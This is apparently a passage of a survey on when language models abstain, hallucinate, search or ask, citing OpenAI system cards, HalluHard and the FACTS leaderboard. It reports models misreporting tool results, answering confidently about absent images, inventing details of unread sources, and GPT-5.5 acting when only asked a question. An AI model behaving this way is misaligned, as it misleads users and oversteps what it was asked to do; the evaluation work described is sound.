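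The likely cause is that reinforcement learning for reasoning usually relies on problems whose answers a program can check, so a model earns no reward for pointing out that a problem has no answer. Kirichenko and colleagues tested each stage of post-training separately in Tülu 3, a family of open models. Abstention improved on most kinds of question during the earlier stages, then declined when training began to reward checkable answers. OpenAI gives a similar explanation for its own models, which may learn to sound confident despite doubts in their reasoning because successful attempts earn a high reward.

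If this is right, developers should be able to reduce the problem by including impossible tasks in training and rewarding the model for saying they are impossible. OpenAI did this with GPT-5. A simpler remedy, a system prompt that described when to abstain, also helped somewhat. It increased abstention in both ordinary and reasoning models, with little increase in needless abstention.

### Missing images and broken tools

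To test how models respond to a missing input, OpenAI removed all the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts in scientific papers. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) reports that o3 still gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5.

This failure differs from getting an obscure fact wrong. A model deciding whether to give someone's birthday has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right, and that estimate will sometimes be wrong. When an image is missing, the prompt contains everything the model needs in order to abstain, so learning more facts or improving calibration would not help. The operator's software can also check whether an image arrived before it calls the model. An error rate close to zero is therefore a reasonable goal for missing images, though not for obscure facts.

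GPT-5's training included tasks that the model could not complete because inputs were missing, the web browser returned errors, or the programming job was impossible. OpenAI rewarded the model for admitting this. The table compares how often o3 and gpt-5-thinking failed on three similar tests and on AbstentionBench, where a failure means answering a question that called for abstention.

| Test | o3 | gpt-5-thinking | Reduction |
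|---|---|---|---|
| Missing images | 87% | 9% | 90% |
| Broken browsing tool | 61% | 11% | 82% |
| Impossible programming tasks | 47% | 17% | 64% |
| AbstentionBench | 56% | 47% | 16% |

The improvement was large where the test resembled the training and small on AbstentionBench, which covers many other reasons for abstaining. This suggests that a model trained to report a missing image does not automatically learn to question a false premise, although the improvement may have been smaller on AbstentionBench because it is a harder test.

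The improvement on missing images also did not last. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card*, published with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, splits the test by how strictly the prompt specified the answer's form.

| Model | Answered anyway, strict format | Answered anyway, lenient format |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 34.3% | 34.1% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 88.8% | 54.0% |

OpenAI explains that some prompts contained instructions such as "Only output an integer", which left no way to say that the image was missing, and that GPT-5.2 prioritized following them. This accounts for only part of the increase, because the rate also rose by 20 percentage points when the format was lenient. Still, the format has a large effect. Moon similarly found that asking for a short reply made a model trained to abstain answer nearly everything. An operator who needs answers in a fixed format should therefore include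 a way to abstain, such as "output an integer, or NA if there is no image".

Despite this, when OpenAI monitored real ChatGPT traffic, it classed only 1.6% of GPT-5.2's responses as deceptive, compared with 7.7% of GPT-5.1's. Deceptive responses include those that invent facts, misreport what a tool returned, or express more certainty in the answer than in the reasoning.

### Errors that build up in long answers

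A long answer gives a model more chances to be wrong. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) compares GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.4 on conversations in which users had reported factual errors by earlier models. GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often, because it made more claims in each response.

For example, if a response makes ten independent claims and each has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is 40%. A better model with a 4% chance of error per claim would have a 41% chance of at least one error if it made 13 claims. A reader given only a single confidence score for the whole response would have little idea which claim to check.

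Claims in a long answer are also rarely independent. Suppose a model has written that Elin Strand died in 1902, a claim to which it assigns a 30% probability. The user then mentions that she was born in 1848 and asks how old she was when she died. The model can subtract and answer "about 54". This looks nearly certain given the earlier text, but it is no more likely to be right than the date. As in the problem about Maria's pay, the uncertainty is lost because the model treats its own guess as a premise.

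A system therefore has to track the uncertainty of each claim and apply it to any claims that depend on it. If the model flags the date, it should also flag the age ("if she did die in 1902, she was about 54"), and if it withholds the date, it should withhold the age. Measuring the model's confidence in the age will not reveal the problem if its earlier answer is still in the context. HALT avoids the problem in step-by-step solutions by deleting everything after the first error, which is safe but discards later steps that might have been right.

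HalluHard measures such errors over several turns. It has 950 opening questions on legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. After the tested model answers one, another language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions. Except on programming questions, the tested model must cite a source for each factual claim. An automated judge then looks for the source, reads it in full where possible, and counts the claim as hallucinated if the source does not exist or does not support it.

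Without web search, the average hallucination rate was 60% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 54% for GPT-5.2 with reasoning. These rates are high partly because many of the questions need specialised details and the standard is strict, counting a true claim with the wrong source as a hallucination. The judge is also imperfect. It agreed with people on 88% of decisions about whether a source supported a claim, while two people agreed with each other on 92.5%.

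Hallucinations became more common in later turns when the questions required citations. Fan and colleagues attribute this to models building on their earlier mistakes, and found that 3–20% of the incorrect references in the first turn reappeared later. In programming conversations, hallucinations became less common over time, because users typically moved from broad requests to narrower, easier ones, such as fixing a single function.

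Reasoning lowered GPT-5.2's hallucination rate on the legal questions, but more reasoning did not always lower it further. The rate was 46% without reasoning, 29% with low effort, 34% with medium effort and 26% with high effort. The model also cited more sources as it reasoned more, which gave it more opportunities for error.

HalluHard would not show whether a model had achieved a low hallucination rate by leaving out too much. Its judge checks up to five randomly chosen claims from each response, which Fan and colleagues argue makes models comparable even if some write less. This equalises the number of claims checked, but a model that made only its five safest claims would still look better than one that gave a fuller answer by adding some doubtful claims to the same five. A fair test of partial abstention in long answers also needs a measure of completeness, such as the one HALT uses.

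### What search changes

A model with web search can look up a fact it is unsure of instead of guessing or abstaining. This solves most of the problem for short questions. Fan and colleagues note that gpt-5-thinking answers 95.1% of SimpleQA questions correctly with search, while OpenAI reports 55% without it.

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes four Google tests of factual accuracy. One measures what models can recall, and another measures what they can find with a search tool.

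| Model | Accuracy from memory | Accuracy with search |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76% | 84% |
| GPT-5 | 56% | 78% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 31% | 73% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16% | 68% |

The two tests use different questions, so the difference between the columns does not measure the effect of search on any one question. But the gap between the best and worst of these models is 60 percentage points when they answer from memory and 16 when they can search. Memorising facts matters much less once a model can search, and recognising when to search matters more.

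The leaderboard ranks models by their average accuracy on the four tests. In the image test, a response is accurate only if it covers the essential facts and contradicts none of them, so a model that declines to answer always fails. The search test is also scored on accuracy, and declining there presumably scores no higher than a wrong answer. If so, the leaderboard has the same flaw Kalai and colleagues criticise in older tests.

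The results on images show how the scoring can affect the ranking. Gemini 2.5 Pro contradicted the facts in 41% of its responses and GPT-5 in 35%, but Gemini covered more of the essential facts and scored higher on accuracy, by 46.9% to 44.1%. Deducting a point for each response with a contradiction would put GPT-5 ahead, by about 9 points per 100 questions to 6. The differences are within the margin of error.

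### When the search falls short

Search results can be relevant without containing the answer. In HalluHard, search made models much better at citing sources that exist, but it helped them less with sticking to what those sources contain. The table shows the share of claims about research papers that failed each check.

| Model | Source missing or wrong | Source does not support the claim |
|---|---|---|
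| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28% | 74% |
| The same, with search | 6% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 39% | 84% |
| The same, with search | 7% | 30% |

This is partly because many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the search results. A model could therefore find a suitable paper but not read its details. It should have left those details out or said that it had not read the full paper, but it often supplied them anyway. Such a hallucination can be more convincing because the reader sees a real source next to the unsupported claim.

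Averaged over all four subjects, search reduced the hallucination rate from 60% to 30% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 54% to 38% for GPT-5.2 with reasoning. Search did not help GPT-5.2 on legal questions, where its rate was 34% without search and 36% with it. More ordinary requests are much easier. OpenAI reports a hallucination rate below 1% for GPT-5.2 with browsing on ChatGPT prompts in five areas, including law and finance. OpenAI counted factual errors rather than unsupported citations, so the two results are compatible.

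Comparing models with search on and off does not show whether they search at the right times. There is reason to doubt that they do, because many models adjust their answers only weakly to their own confidence. Confidence alone would also be a poor basis for deciding when to search for facts that have changed since training, because the model may assign high confidence to the old answer. Always searching is safer for questions about such facts.

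The search tool may also fail altogether, as in OpenAI's test with a broken browsing tool. GPT-5 brought a large improvement on that test, and it lasted, with GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 both failing about 9% of the time. GPT-5's large improvement on the missing-images test did not last.

### Guessing, searching or asking

An agent, meaning a model that carries out a task over several steps, can also ask the user. Suppose an agent is asked the question about the dog's prednisone. It has the dog's breed, Labrador, but not her weight. A correct dose earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 9 and no answer earns 0, so by Chow's rule the agent should give a dose only if its confidence is above 90%. It also loses 0.05 points for each search, to account for time and computation, and 0.10 points for each question, to account for the owner's time and patience. The probabilities below are invented too.

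| Action | Chance the dose is right | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Guess that she weighs 30 kg | 20% | −7.00 |
| Search the web for a Labrador's usual weight, then answer | 40% | −5.05 |
| Decline to answer | – | 0.00 |
| Find her weight in the vet's records, then answer | 95% | 0.45 |
| Ask the owner for her weight, then answer | 98% | 0.70 |

The web search doubles the chance of a correct dose but leaves it far below 90%, because it finds relevant text about the breed, whereas the agent needs a fact about one dog. An agent that answered after any successful search would do almost as badly as one that guessed. Asking the owner is best here, but if the interruption lowered the score by more than 0.35 points, the agent should use the vet's records instead. If neither were available, it could still explain that the prescription means 5 mg for each kilogram the dog weighs, which is useful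 and requires no guess.

The best action depends on who has the missing information. If the question were whether prednisone can be given with another drug, the owner probably wouldn't know, so the agent should search. If it were how long this dog will live, neither asking the owner nor searching would answer it.

Developers have reasons to make agents ask fewer questions, since needless ones make an agent less useful, much as over-abstention does. OpenAI describes asking for less guidance as one of GPT-5.5's improvements, and its tests for GPT-5.4 count unnecessary requests for confirmation as a fault. But in tests based on OpenAI's internal programming work, GPT-5.5 was also more likely than GPT-5.4 to take action when the user had only asked a question. A wrong guess by an agent can do more harm than a wrong sentence in a chat, because the agent may act on the guess several times before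 anyone sees it. An agent that has to guess should therefore state the value it assumed, so that the user can correct it and anything that depends on it.
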